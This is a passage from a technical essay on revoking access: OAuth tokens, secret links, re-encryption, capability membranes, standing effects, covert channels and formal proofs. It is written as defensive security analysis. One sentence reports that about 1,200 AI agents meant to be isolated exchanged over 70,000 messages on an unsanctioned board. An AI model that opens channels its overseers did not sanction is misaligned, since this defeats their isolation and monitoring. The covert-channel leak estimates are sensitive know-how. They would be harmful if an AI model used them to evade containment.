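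The draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a broader request that a company's security tool or login service could send to the issuer. The issuer would revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again before issuing new ones. This would help an administrator who doesn't know which tokens exist. But if Bob had received his tokens on Alice's account, every other program connected to her account would lose access too.

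If nobody voids a refresh token, it may last a very long time. Watson (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". His draft would have issuers tell programs how long the user's permission lasts and how long a program may hold a refresh token without using it.

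In his example, the user gives permission for 10 days, and the program must use its refresh token at least every 7 days. If the program does so on day 2, it must do so again within 7 days, and 8 days of permission remain. If it next does so on day 7, both limits are 3 days away. If it instead leaves the first token unused for 8 days, the token will have expired, although the user's permission has 2 days left.

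The limit on unused tokens helps clear out forgotten ones, and Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues also recommend one in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. This limit won't stop Bob if he is still active, because he only has to renew once within each period. Only a limit on the permission itself would stop him, and Watson's draft allows permission with no fixed end. An issuer that supports the draft can indicate this by leaving out the permission's lifetime or returning a very large value, such as 315,569,520 seconds (ten years).

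Whether Ted can use a copy of Bob's refresh token depends on what kind of program Bob is. If Bob runs on a server and has his own password or key with the issuer, OAuth requires the issuer to refuse the refresh token if anyone else presents it, so Ted would have to copy that credential as well. A phone app can't keep a password secret from the phone's owner. For such programs, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the issuer either to tie the refresh token to a secret key or to use rotation, in which each renewal produces a new refresh token and invalidates the old one.

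Suppose Bob sends Ted refresh token R1, and Ted uses it first. The issuer gives Ted R2 and invalidates R1. When Bob later presents R1, the issuer can detect that two parties have used the same grant but can't determine which is legitimate, so it revokes R2. Neither can then get new access tokens, though Ted may still have one that works until it expires.

Rotation exposes Ted only if somebody presents an old token. If Alice shuts Bob's program down at noon without voiding anything at the issuer, Ted can present R2, then R3, and so on, and rotation won't expose him because the program is no longer running to present a token he has already used.

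Alice can't assume that changing her password will cut off Bob's access, though many people change theirs to lock out an intruder. The best-practice document permits an issuer to revoke refresh tokens after a password change or a logout but does not require it.

### Session cookies and API keys

When someone logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends back with each later request. A site that keeps a table of sessions can delete the session's row when the user logs out, and every copy of the cookie then stops working. Other sites put the session's details in the cookie itself and sign it. Logging out of such a site may only delete the browser's copy, in which case a copy that Bob made earlier works until it expires. The user sees the same login page after logging out of either kind of site, so they can't tell from it whether Bob's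 copy still works.

API keys are simpler, since the account's owner can normally delete one on a settings page. But many have no expiry date, and those keep working if the owner forgets to delete them.

### Secret links

A secret link gives anyone who has the address access to a page or file. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, Tennison's guidance for the Technical Architecture Group of the W3C, the web standards body, gives examples that include password-reset links, private calendar addresses, and guest passes for photographs on Flickr. The person who shared the item can usually void the link. Google Calendar let users reset a private address, which disabled all previous access through it, and Flickr let users view and expire the guest passes they had made.

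Tennison considers a password-reset site that stops accepting each link after 15 minutes. She thinks this is secure enough for many purposes, but a motivated attacker who intercepts the email could still use the link within that time. A site can also make the link stop working after its first use. The short lifetime matters because web addresses are saved in many places, such as browser histories and server logs, and a browser may pass the address to another site that the page links to.

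Meijer objected to the advice that secret links should expire. If a link gives very little access, he argued, it may be safer to leave it working than to make the user authorise the program again with a login or a much more powerful link. He has a point when renewal exposes a password to a program that never needed one, but his argument is weaker when Alice can create a new link on her own side and send Bob only that.

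Tennison recommends that the server reply with either 410 ("gone") or 404 ("not found") after a link expires. She sees little practical difference, except that 410 requires the site to remember old links, which also prevents it from reusing an address for something new. 410 is more useful for testing a revocation, because a mistyped address also produces a 404. Similarly, OAuth's revocation service returns a 200 even when the token is mistyped.

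### Signed storage links

Bob's download link looks like any other secret link, but a server may check it differently. Many cloud storage services let a program create a link by signing the file's name, the permitted action and an expiry time with a key it already has. The program doesn't need to contact the service to do this, so the service may have no record that the link exists. Alice can't ask for a list of such links or delete one from a table.

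A signed link to a file in Amazon's storage service, S3, can last up to seven days. The link relies on the signer's key and permissions, so it stops working early if an administrator disables that key or removes the signer's permission to read the file. A link signed with temporary credentials also stops working when those credentials expire, even if the link has a later expiry time.

Alice therefore needs to know who signed Bob's link. If Bob signed it with a key that she created for him alone, cancelling the key also ends the link. If the project service signed it with the key it uses for all its customers, cancelling that key would break every link signed with it. She might do better to rename the file so that Bob's link points to nothing, though everyone else who used the old name would then need the new one. Bob would still have any copy he had already downloaded.

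In Microsoft's Azure storage, a signed link can refer to a policy stored with the service, and deleting the policy voids every link that refers to it. The service then has to look up the policy each time someone uses the link, as well as check the signature. If Alice sets up a separate policy for Bob, she can void his links without affecting anyone else's.

### One string for each recipient

If Alice's accounting program and nightly backup use the same API key as Bob, she can't void it at noon without stopping them too. She first has to find every program that uses the key, give the accounting program and the backup a new one, and check that they work. Bob keeps his access until she finishes. Under pressure, she might well decide to leave the key alone. If she had created a separate key for each of the three in the morning, she could have deleted Bob's without thinking about the others.

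Tennison makes the same point about secret links. Services tend to create one link for everyone with a given kind of access, so revoking it after a leak affects them all. She suggests letting users generate several links to the same item and give each person a different one. This also helps trace a leak, since a link that turns up in the wrong place identifies the person who received it.

A separate string for each job can also be worthwhile. If Bob uses the same key to write Alice's weekly sales summary, she can't end his morning's work on the project without losing the summary.

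Separate strings let Alice cut off the people she dealt with herself, but Bob may have passed some of his access on to Ted. The HPE system that Karp helped design offers a way to handle this, because the holder of an opaque token can't make a weaker version alone. Bob has to exchange his token with the issuer for, for example, one that only allows reading the folder, which he can then give to Ted. During the exchange, the issuer can create a record for Ted and link it to Bob's.

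When Ted makes a request, the server looks up his record, then Bob's, then Alice's, and refuses if any of them is void. This is the one lookup per step that Karp described. Alice can void Ted's record without affecting Bob. If she voids Bob's, Ted and anyone further down the chain also lose access, and she doesn't have to find their tokens. At 5,000 requests a second and four steps per chain, the server would do 20,000 lookups a second, which is a light load for a table held in memory.

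The disadvantage is that Bob must be able to reach the issuer whenever he wants to share. Karp says people usually choose certificates because a holder can pass on access offline, but then the issuer may not learn about Ted until he makes a request. Bob can also ignore the exchange and send Ted a copy of his own token, and then Alice can only cut them off together.

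## Information that has already been read

Bob still has the full text of Alice's customer list, and no issuer can void his copy. Alice might say she has revoked his read access to the list, but she could mean three different things.

She may mean that Bob won't see later versions. Access control can ensure this. If she adds a customer at 14:00 and the server checks Bob's rights on each request, he won't see the new name.

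She may mean that he can't read the current version again. Access control can ensure this only if he kept no copy, because he could read a copy without contacting a server.

Or she may mean that Bob can't use what he learned, which access control can't ensure at all. If the list shows that a customer's contract ends in March, whoever runs Bob can approach that customer in February without opening a file.

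Even keeping Bob away from later versions depends on when the system checks his rights. Unix checks them only when a program opens a file. Hopwood (2011), in *question about sharing*, demonstrated this on Linux by opening a file for writing and then removing the permission to write to it. He couldn't open the file a second time, but he could still write through the first connection. Reading works the same way, so if Bob opened the list at 11:59 and Alice edits that file in place at 14:00, he can read her edits. She could prevent this by stopping his program or by saving the new version as a separate file, which his open connection doesn't let him read.

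### Strings that contain decryption keys

A decryption key works on any computer that has the encrypted file. Unlike an API key, it works without anyone's approval, so no one can block its use.

Tahoe-LAFS, a free storage system that spreads encrypted files over many servers, puts such a key in each file's access string, which it calls a cap. The name is short for capability, although a cap is text. Someone with a file's read cap can find the file, download it and decrypt it. The designers assumed that anyone might obtain the encrypted data, or ciphertext. One of them, O'Whielacronx (2011), writes in *revocation of read-access to an immutable file* that this lets people use servers that attackers might take over, since the ciphertext alone reveals little more than the file's length.

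The same design makes reading hard to revoke. O'Whielacronx points out that once Alice, a file's owner, has given Bob the decryption key, she can't "un-give" it. She can only try to keep the ciphertext from him by asking the servers to delete it. An attacker who controls one of the servers might pretend to comply and sell the ciphertext to Bob. Bob might also run a script that downloads every file as soon as he receives its key, so Alice would have to get the file deleted before the script downloaded it. If the deletion succeeds, everyone else loses the file too, unless she stored a separately encrypted copy for each reader.

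Some servers may also be offline when Alice asks. Warner (2011), another Tahoe-LAFS developer, calls this an unsolvable trade-off, since spreading data over ten servers makes it easy to read but means the owner has to reach all ten to remove it. The trade-off can be much less severe if readers need several pieces to rebuild a secret. As Warner (2009) noted in an earlier proposal, *one-shot distributed revocable forwarding slots*, the owner then only has to delete enough pieces to leave too few to rebuild it. The table assumes that each server is online 90% of the time, independently of the others, and deletes what it is told to.

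| How Alice stores the file | Chance that a reader can get it | Chance that she can withdraw it at once |
|---|---|---|
| On one server | 90% | 90% |
| As ten full copies | Almost 100% | 35% |
| As ten pieces, any three of which rebuild it | Almost 100% | 93% |
| As ten pieces, any five of which rebuild it | 99.99% | 99.8% |

These figures only matter if Bob hasn't downloaded the file yet.

Alice keeps more control if Bob never receives the key. O'Whielacronx (2011), in *question about sharing*, explains that she can run a gateway that fetches and decrypts files for him under whatever access rules she chooses. Bob then has to rely on her gateway to be online and to send him the true contents. Card (2016), in *capability revocation etc*, described work on such a membrane, which would use capabilities on people's behalf so that the owner could revoke someone's access by editing a list.

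Alice can give Bob a key to a changing file and still shut him out of later versions. In Warner's 2009 sketch, Alice encrypts each new version with a fresh key. She stores copies of that key in a table with one row per reader, each encrypted so that only that reader can recover it. To revoke Bob's access, she removes his row and leaves him out when she saves the next version.

Revoking the power to write is easier, because servers and readers can refuse a change. O'Whielacronx needed this after he accidentally leaked the secrets that controlled his blog, which he kept on Tahoe-LAFS. In *Access control and permissions on a tahoe grid* (O'Whielacronx, 2009), he proposed a special message that would permanently freeze a file. It would have let him post the blog's new address and freeze the old one before anyone wrote there in his name. He opened a ticket for the feature, *revocable write authority*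 (zooko, 2010), and twice postponed it for lack of time. Although he had called this the easiest kind of revocation to build, the ticket was still marked "new" in April 2026.

He was less interested in revoking access to a file that never changes, because the reader might have saved a copy. He relayed a suggestion that the software offer to "send the file" rather than share it, which would give Alice a more accurate idea of what she was about to do.

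### Immediate and lazy re-encryption

Alice can also re-encrypt the stored files with a new key and give that key to everyone except Bob. *Plutus* (Kallahalla, Riedel and colleagues, 2003) describes a file system in which owners hand out the keys and the server can't read the files. The owner can re-encrypt every file Bob could read as soon as his access is revoked, or leave each file under its old key until somebody next changes it. The second option, called lazy re-encryption, comes from an earlier system called Cepheus.

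| What Bob wants to read after losing access | Immediate re-encryption | Lazy re-encryption |
|---|---|---|
| A file that has changed since | He can't read the new version | He can't read the new version |
| An unchanged file, when he kept the key but no copy | He can't read it once re-encryption is finished | He can read it if he can get the ciphertext from the server |
| An unchanged file, when he kept a copy | He can read it | He can read it |

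Lazy re-encryption therefore only keeps Bob away from future versions. If nobody ever edits an archive, he can go on reading it indefinitely.

Immediate re-encryption also protects unchanged files if Bob kept only the key, but it takes longer the more data there is. One pass over a terabyte at 100 megabytes a second takes about 2.8 hours, or twice that if Alice has to download everything and then upload it again at the same speed. Bob can read any file she hasn't re-encrypted yet, so she should start with the most sensitive ones.

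The groups of files that Kallahalla and colleagues measured on a shared computer were much smaller. The largest group belonging to an ordinary user held 17 gigabytes, and the average was 0.6. At the speeds they recorded on a 2003 machine, decrypting and re-encrypting the largest group would take nearly an hour and a half, and an average one about three minutes. The total time grows with the number of revocations, which can be common. Seven months of logs from MIT's file system contained 29,203 removals of users from access lists, or about 140 a day.

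Lazy re-encryption saves most of this work but leaves files encrypted under a mixture of old and new keys. In Plutus, readers need to store only the newest key, because they can calculate the older ones from it. The owner makes each new key by raising the current one to a secret power, dividing by a large number N and keeping the remainder. Readers reverse this by doing the same calculation with a public power. In an example with numbers far too small for real use, N is 33, the secret power is 7 and the public power is 3. If Bob's key is 2, the next key is 29, because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 29 when divided by 33. A reader with the new key can recover the old one, because 29³ is 24,389, which leaves 2 when divided by 33. With numbers of a realistic size, Bob couldn't calculate the next key from his own without the secret power.

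However, anyone copying the published protocol should check later work first. *Automated formal analysis of a protocol for secure file sharing* (2008), a talk announcement from UC Santa Cruz, reports previously unknown attacks on the protocol and a corrected version.

The server could also refuse to send Bob the old files, which would take much less work than re-encrypting them. Kallahalla and colleagues accept that this would stop him if he acted alone, but not if he had the server's help.

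Re-encrypting keys can take a lot of computation even when re-encrypting the files is postponed. Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016), in *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*, simulated encrypted cloud storage using access rules from real organisations. Although they chose lazy re-encryption for efficiency, they found that removing one user from a role could require hundreds or thousands of encryptions.

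*Mix&Slice for Efficient Access Revocation on Outsourced Data* proposes a faster form of immediate re-encryption. The owner encrypts the file in large blocks, so that every bit of a block affects all of that block's output, and then cuts the result into fragments that each contain bits from every block. Nobody can reconstruct any part of the file without all the fragments, so the owner can revoke Bob's access by re-encrypting just one. If Alice had cut her terabyte into 1,000 fragments, she would have to process only one gigabyte, which takes 10 seconds at 100 megabytes a second. But Bob could still read the file if he had saved a copy of that fragment and could get the others.

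### Whether it is too late

Kallahalla and colleagues defend lazy re-encryption by saying that a revoked reader could have copied the unchanged files to floppy disks while he still had access. By the same argument, any revocation of read access can seem pointless.

The argument holds for a small file, or for one that Bob is known to have opened. It is much weaker for a large collection, because he may not have copied everything he could. At 10 megabytes a second, Bob could download at most 108 gigabytes from 09:00 to 12:00, or about 11% of a terabyte. If reliable server logs show that he opened 12 files out of 10,000, immediate re-encryption would protect the other 9,988, as long as he had their keys but not their ciphertext.

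A participant in the 2011 discussion said that when data changes quickly, later versions may matter more than the current one, and O'Whielacronx agreed. For example, a price list that Bob copied at noon may be of little use to him by the end of the week.

Revocation also helps with mistakes. Another participant worried about sending a link to "Jones, Fred" instead of "Jones, Frank". Warner suggested sending a link to a forwarder, a small service that gives out the real cap on request and records that it has done so. If Alice notices her mistake in time, she can turn off the forwarder and check whether Fred has already collected the cap, and if he hasn't, the mistake has done no harm.

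Revoking Bob's access also limits what an intruder can get by breaking into his machine later. If Alice revoked his access at noon and the break-in happens a month later, the intruder gets only what Bob kept. Had she left his access in place because she thought revocation was pointless, the intruder could read everything Bob could, including all the updates since noon.

### Copies in other places

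Alice also has to consider copies that other systems made while the information was available. A search engine may keep a cached copy of a page and an index of its words. A nightly backup may contain last week's customer list, and Bob's report may name the five largest customers. Changing the permissions on the original file usually affects none of these. Deleting the list doesn't remove the names from the report, and restoring an old backup can bring back both the list and its old permissions. AI systems can also hold copies in their context, memory or training data.

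In February 2025 the security company Lasso reported a large case involving GitHub, a website where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Lasso had briefly made one of its repositories public by mistake. After Lasso made it private again, GitHub correctly returned a "not found" page. But Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, could still show some of the contents because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached them while the repository was public.

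To find other cases, Lasso listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, checked which ones GitHub no longer showed, and searched Bing's cache for them (*Wayback Copilot*, 2025). It recovered data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations and found more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets.

These numbers come from Lasso, which sells AI security products. They count what Lasso extracted from Bing's cache, which isn't the same as testing Copilot on every repository. They may also include deleted repositories, since GitHub gives the same reply for deleted and private ones. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reports that Amazon denied being affected. Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by its research.

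Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it "low severity" and called the caching acceptable, but soon removed the links to cached pages from Bing's search results and closed the website that served them. TechCrunch dates the removal of the links to December, while Lasso's press release (2025) dates the restriction of the cache to January.

After the fix, people could no longer open the cached pages, but Lasso found that Copilot still could. On 14 January 2025, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub. The February reports describe no further fix, so they support only the conclusion that Microsoft had blocked public access but not Copilot's at that time.

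To check that the contents were private again, an owner would have had to test GitHub and every system that had copied them.

### Making the knowledge less useful

Alice can't make Bob forget the customer list, but she may be able to make what he knows less valuable. Lasso advised the affected organisations to revoke or replace any exposed keys, which would make the cached copies useless. In the same way, Alice could change a door code or move a confidential meeting. This works only if she can change the fact and tell everyone who relies on it before Bob uses what he knows. It won't work for a customer's date of birth, or for a trade secret that a competitor has already learned.

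She could also have given Bob only the regional totals instead of the list, since a report on sales by region needs nothing more. A small service could have calculated them without showing him any customer's record, but she would have had to set it up before he read the list and limit how he could combine his questions. Suppose Bob asks for the total sales to all 40 customers in a region and gets £412,000, then asks for the total without one named customer and gets £389,000. The difference shows that this customer spent £23,000. To guard against this, the service could offer only a fixed set of totals or add small random errors to its answers, though the errors would make the report less precise.

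Contracts and laws can require people to delete information. Alice's contract with the company that runs Bob could require the company to delete the list and every copy by a set date. If the list contains personal data and EU data-protection law applies, a company that processes it for her must generally delete or return it when the work ends, unless another law requires keeping it.

Such duties work only if the company can find its copies, including those in backups and those it passed to others, and if Alice can enforce them. Enforcement may be difficult if the company is in another country or she can't tell who has the list. A signed statement that the company has deleted everything doesn't prove it. Before sharing the list, Alice could have added an invented customer with an email address that she used nowhere else. A sales message to that address after the deletion date would suggest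 that somebody still had a copy.

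## Actions and messages that never passed through the membrane

Bob's webhook never passed through Alice's membrane, because he registered it over a network connection he already had. Even a perfect membrane can disable only what passes through it, so revoking it cuts Bob off from the project only if every path between them runs through a wrapper.

### The complete-path condition

Miller can rely on this condition because objects in his model can affect each other only by sending messages over references, and he sums up the rules for getting new references as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If only a few objects link two groups, those objects control everything that passes between them. If those objects are all wrappers in one membrane, a single switch can separate the groups.

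Alice can use the same reasoning as a check by deleting the membrane's wrappers from the map of references and looking for any remaining route between Bob and the project. She should ignore the direction of the arrows, because two programs with access to the same log can leave messages for each other there, even if neither has a reference to the other.

The check is only as reliable as the map of references, which on an ordinary computer leaves out many ways that programs can act. So an owner's belief that some programs are isolated is weak evidence that they are. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

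### Ambient authority

Bob's network connection is an example of ambient authority, which is power a program can exercise without selecting it or being handed it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for saved games. Ordinary operating systems run it with all of the player's authority, so it could search their email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. A membrane around the saved-games file would not protect the email.

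Miller explains where this power comes from by looking at loaders, the parts of a system that turn code into a running program. Ideally, Alice gives the loader Bob's code and a list of references, and Bob starts with exactly those. But many loaders also accept magic names, Miller's term for words in the code that the loader connects to something Alice never listed. The E loader does this for a few names, such as `true` and `false`, which give a program no power. Unix system calls do much more harm, because any program can use them to request a file or a connection. KeyKOS system calls only let a program use capabilities it already holds.

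To find out what Bob can do without her help, Alice can write a small test program and run it where Bob runs, without giving it any references. If the test program can open a file or reach a website, so can Bob. Running Bob himself with no references would be a weaker test, because he might not try everything.

If the test finds any such access, Alice can remove it from Bob's surroundings and give him back the part he needs as an object. For example, if the report uses exchange rates from one website, she can block his network access and pass him an object that fetches pages only from that site. The object reaches him through the membrane, so it stops working at noon along with the folder.

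KeyKOS let a customer check this before a program started. A supplier could package a program with built-in capabilities, which Miller calls holes, and the customer could refuse any package with a hole she didn't approve of.

### Shared variables

In Java, two pieces of code can exchange direct object references without sending each other a message. A static variable belongs to a class rather than to any one object, so all code that uses the class shares a single copy. Suppose the project's code keeps the most recently opened project in the static variable `Recent.project`. If Bob's code can use the class `Recent`, it can read the variable and get a direct reference to the project. The membrane's `wrap` function never runs, so the reference still works after noon.

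Miller first says that variables like this put Java and Smalltalk outside his model. Later in the thesis he refines this, saying that a class can count as an object that contains its static variables, in which case Alice could decide whether Bob gets it. Java lets her do this for many classes by choosing what each name in Bob's code refers to. The problem, in Miller's view, is that she can't do it for certain system classes, some of which give a program power over the outside world.

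A reviewer can find the problem by searching the code for static variables that can change. Marking a variable `final` isn't enough to make it safe, because code that can't replace a list can still add to it. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java that Miller describes, requires every static variable to be final and to contain only data that can't change at any depth. In ordinary Java, Alice could load a separate copy of the class for Bob's code, so each side has its own variable.

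The same thing happens on a larger scale with a shared folder, a cache or a database table. These usually carry only data, but that data can include API keys and instructions. If a script on Alice's side reads its settings from a folder that Bob can write to, Bob can still control the script after noon. Alice should look for any place that one side can write to and the other can read. If Bob only needs to read from it, she can remove his write access.

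### A second reference

A membrane wraps only the references that go through it. If Bob already had a direct reference to the project at 09:00, left over from a job last month, or if Alice's colleague Dave gave him one at 10:00, Alice's switch does not affect it.

She can detect this by counting calls at the project and at the forwarders she knows about. If the project received 215 calls from outside during the morning, and those forwarders passed on a total of 212, then three calls came by another route. Any call from Bob that reaches the project after noon would also show that another route exists.

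Alice can't delete the extra reference. Miller points out that she can limit what she gives Bob, but that a power to remove rights he already had would violate his security. She could have avoided the problem by wrapping the project when she created it and giving each person, including Dave, access through a separate membrane. If Dave then passed his reference to Bob, she could turn off Dave's membrane.

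She could also start a new copy of Bob and choose everything it begins with. Miller compares this to a customer buying a pocket calculator, before wireless, from a manufacturer she didn't trust. The customer could safely type in her finances because she could see that no wires came out of the box. With software, the supplier provides only the code and the customer provides all the references. A supplier who won't accept those terms can decline to take part.

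This works only if Alice controls the machine, or trusts whoever does. If the supplier runs Bob on its own servers, she can't see what else he is connected to. Miller says cryptography doesn't help, because it can protect the messages between two machines but can't reveal either machine's other connections.

### A helper outside the membrane

Bob may be able to change the project without a reference to it. Suppose Alice's accounting program has its own access to the project, accepts messages from Bob, and changes a customer's billing address whenever somebody asks. After Bob loses the project object at noon, the program will still make changes for him, relaying his requests as Alice did in the password-file example. The switch doesn't affect the program's access because that access doesn't depend on Bob's membrane.

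The project's log won't show that Bob requested the changes, since it lists them under the accounting program's name. To find out, Alice would have to look at the messages the accounting program received and notice a request from Bob just before each change. Before lending Bob anything, she could also list every program that accepts his messages and can use the project.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave a rule for this case. Confinement means preventing a program from passing information or authority outside a set boundary. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. Lampson's customer trusts a program if she believes it won't leak her data or help its caller leak it.

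To follow the rule strictly, Alice would have to put the accounting program's access behind Bob's switch, which would stop the accounts at noon. She could instead read the program's code to confirm that it ignores Bob, or change it to act through a reference that the requester sends. `cat` worked this way when the shell gave it files that were already open. With that change, Bob's requests would fail after noon because he can send only his wrapped project, while everyone else's would keep working.

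### Standing effects

Even if Alice closes all these paths at noon, whatever Bob set up while they were open may keep running. This is called a standing effect.

| What Bob set up | What happens after 12:00 |
|---|---|
| A webhook | The service sends a message to Bob's address whenever the project changes |
| A scheduled job | The scheduler runs Bob's script every night, usually with the power of the account he saved it under |
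| A mail-forwarding rule | The mail server sends a copy of each new message to an outside address |
| A new user account | Anyone who knows the password can log in |
| A new API key | Anyone who has the key can use the service |

A service carries out the webhook, the job and the forwarding rule, so they no longer depend on Bob. Alice could delete his program and wipe the machine it ran on, and the job would still run at 02:00. These arrangements can also undo protection she thought she had. After noon Bob can't read new versions of the customer list, but if she adds a customer at 14:00 and the webhook's messages include the changed record, the webhook still sends the new name to his address.

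A new account or key gives access again to whoever knows the password or has the key, and it can be used to create more standing effects. If Bob created an account at 11:00, somebody could log in to it at 13:00 and create a key. Alice would miss that key if she searched only for things Bob made between 09:00 and 12:00. For each item she finds, she also has to look for anything created through it, at any later time.

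Miller's thesis contains a small example of a standing effect, although he uses it to discuss a different problem. A bank account program keeps a list of listeners and calls each one whenever the balance changes. A finance program registers a listener once, and from then on any withdrawal that takes the balance below $4,000 triggers a $1,000 deposit.

If Bob registers a listener like this through a membrane, every call to it fails after noon, so the membrane does disable this standing effect. But the revoked wrapper stays on the list of listeners, and Miller warns that in a simple version of the program, a listener that raises an error can prevent others from receiving the update. After the revocation, Alice's own spreadsheet might no longer show the right balance. To avoid this, the account program should catch the error and remove the listener that caused it.

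A webhook doesn't stop in the same way, because Bob registers it by supplying an address, which is text. Even if he had registered it through the membrane, the address would have crossed unwrapped, and the service would have kept sending messages there. Alice could have asked Bob to supply a listener object that posts to his address. The account or project would then need the membrane's wrapper around that object to send him updates, so revocation would stop them. A service that accepts only addresses could get a similar result by recording which grant of access each webhook or job came from and checking that the grant is still valid before every run.

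### Completed acts

During the morning Bob may also have sent an email, paid an invoice or deleted a record. These acts are complete, so Alice has nothing to switch off and can only reverse them or make up for them. She might restore the record from a backup and ask for the payment back. She can't take back an email once someone has read it, but she can send a correction.

Alice can tell a completed act from a standing effect by asking whether anything more will happen if nobody intervenes. Some actions are both. If Bob signed up for a monthly service at 10:00, the first payment is complete, but the service will charge him again next month, and refunding the first payment wouldn't stop the second.

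A membrane can prevent an action by refusing the call or holding it until Alice approves. Once a message has gone to the outside world, no reference leads back to it, so the membrane cannot undo it.

### Covert and side channels

Alice might remove every path designed for communication and still leave Bob a way to receive information. Lampson considered a customer who runs a service program she doesn't trust and wants to stop it from sending her data to its owner. Some of the leaks he lists use storage, such as a file that the owner can collect later. Others use what he calls legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which has to reach the owner and whose amount can encode something about the customer's data.

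Lampson also describes covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. His example is a program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other programs on that computer can observe. The signal may be faint and noisy, but he points out that noise only slows the channel, and information can still get through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

Unlike a covert channel, a side channel doesn't need a sender that is trying to communicate. It leaks information through behaviour that anyone can observe, such as how long a task takes. If the project takes longer to search for a real customer than for an invented one, Bob might learn from the delay who the customers are.

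With a membrane, covert channels matter most after revocation. Until access is revoked at noon, a dishonest part of the project can give Bob a key by returning it as text, which the membrane lets through. Revocation blocks that route, but if Bob's program is still running on the same computer, the dishonest part may be able to communicate with it through the computer's load.

Lampson notes that a leak through these channels usually leaves no sign that it happened, whereas a customer who gets wrong results at least has the results as evidence. He also doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

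Lampson proposed several defences. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough, but he considered this quite impractical, since even a request to the operating system can leak information. He also suggested letting the customer decide everything that goes into the remaining channels. She would work out the bill herself from the supplier's published prices, and the supplier could refuse the job if it disagreed. For covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing it down. Lampson accepted that this could add a lot of overhead. A customer who could tolerate some leakage might prefer to limit how much information a channel can carry. Alice could more simply stop Bob's program at noon or run it on a separate computer from the start.

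Miller's thesis doesn't cover any of this. He explains in a footnote that it examines models, not working systems, and so "we ignore covert and side channels". Miller and Shapiro's paper from three years earlier has nearly the same footnote. The claim that a membrane separates two sides even when both are trying to stay connected therefore applies only to overt communication.

### How much a slow channel can carry

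Limiting a channel's capacity works well for documents but badly for keys. The time a leak takes is its size in bits divided by the channel's capacity in bits per second. In the table, a character is eight bits and a megabyte is a million bytes.

| What leaks | Size in bits | At 1 bit a second | At 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit API key | 128 | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
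| A customer's name, 20 characters | 160 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| A letter, 2,000 characters | 16,000 | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| A one-megabyte document | 8 million | 93 days | 22 hours |
| A one-gigabyte database | 8 billion | About 250 years | 2.5 years |

An administrator who is worried about documents has reason to care about a channel that carries only one bit a second. The channel is far too slow for the documents themselves, but it can carry the API key in about two minutes. If a document is on a server that accepts the key, whoever receives the key has the authority to download the document over an ordinary connection, which takes another second.

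The same arithmetic applies to bills. Lampson thought a strict format could limit a bill to a few bits or tens of bits of information. If Bob charges a whole number of pounds from £1 to £1,024, each bill can carry at most 10 bits, so a 128-bit key would need 13 bills. Sending them takes over a year at one bill a month, but only a day if he charges separately for each of 13 short reports.

How slow a channel has to be depends on how long the key works.

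| How long the key works | The whole key can leak in time unless the channel is slower than |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | One bit every 7 seconds |
| 3 hours | One bit every 84 seconds |
| 30 days | One bit every 5.6 hours |
| No expiry date | No rate is slow enough |

These limits are too generous if the receiver can guess part of the key. Suppose the key decrypts a file that Ted already has, so he can test guesses on his own computer. If 98 of the key's 128 bits leak, about a billion possibilities remain, and at a billion guesses a second he could try them all in about a second. An online service that blocks repeated wrong guesses would make guessing the remaining bits much harder.

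The calculation gives Alice another reason to have the issuer void a key at noon, even if she believes Bob never saw it. If the key was anywhere on the project's side, it might have leaked through an unnoticed channel in the morning, or might still do so in the afternoon.

### What the formal proof covers

In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) presented the first general proofs for several capability patterns, including the caretaker and the membrane. They proved a property called robust safety and checked every step with Coq, a program for verifying proofs, so the evidence for that property is strong.

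Robust safety concerns assertions, which are statements that must be true whenever a program reaches them. For instance, a trusted program might assert that a memory cell always contains an even number. The theorem guarantees that untrusted code cannot make an assertion fail if the trusted program gives it only values from which no code can extract a direct reference to the trusted program's private memory.

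The theorem protects the trusted program's data from corruption but doesn't keep it secret. In the paper's example, a trusted program stores the number 2 in a private cell and gives untrusted code a function that can read the cell but not change it. Swasey and colleagues prove that the cell will always contain 2. The same proof would work if the number were Alice's API key, which the untrusted code could then read. The paper's rules treat every plain number as safe to share, just as Miller's membrane lets data through unwrapped.

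A proof of secrecy would have to compare two runs of the program that differ only in the secret and show that the untrusted code can't tell them apart. Swasey and colleagues mention earlier research on such properties, which they call relational, and say their own goals are different.

The theorem also assumes the complete-path condition. The untrusted code starts with no references to memory, so it can't have a second reference from somewhere else. The language in the proof has functions, memory and concurrent programs, but no files, network or clock. An engineer applying the result to a real system still has to show that the system leaves no other path open.

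Swasey and colleagues prove the off switch correct for the caretaker only. Their caretaker can wrap any number of functions behind one switch. A lock keeps calls and switching from overlapping, so turning the caretaker off has to wait for any call in progress to finish. In their example, the trusted program turns the caretaker off, changes a cell from 0 to 1, changes it back and turns the caretaker on again. The untrusted code is allowed to see only even numbers in that cell, and the proof shows that it never sees the 1.

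The membrane in the paper inspects each value that crosses it and replaces private memory locations with substitutes that are safe to share, but it can't be revoked. Miller's membrane extends to everything that crosses it and can be revoked all at once. The paper doesn't prove anything about a membrane with both of those properties.

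## Why language-model agents are affected most

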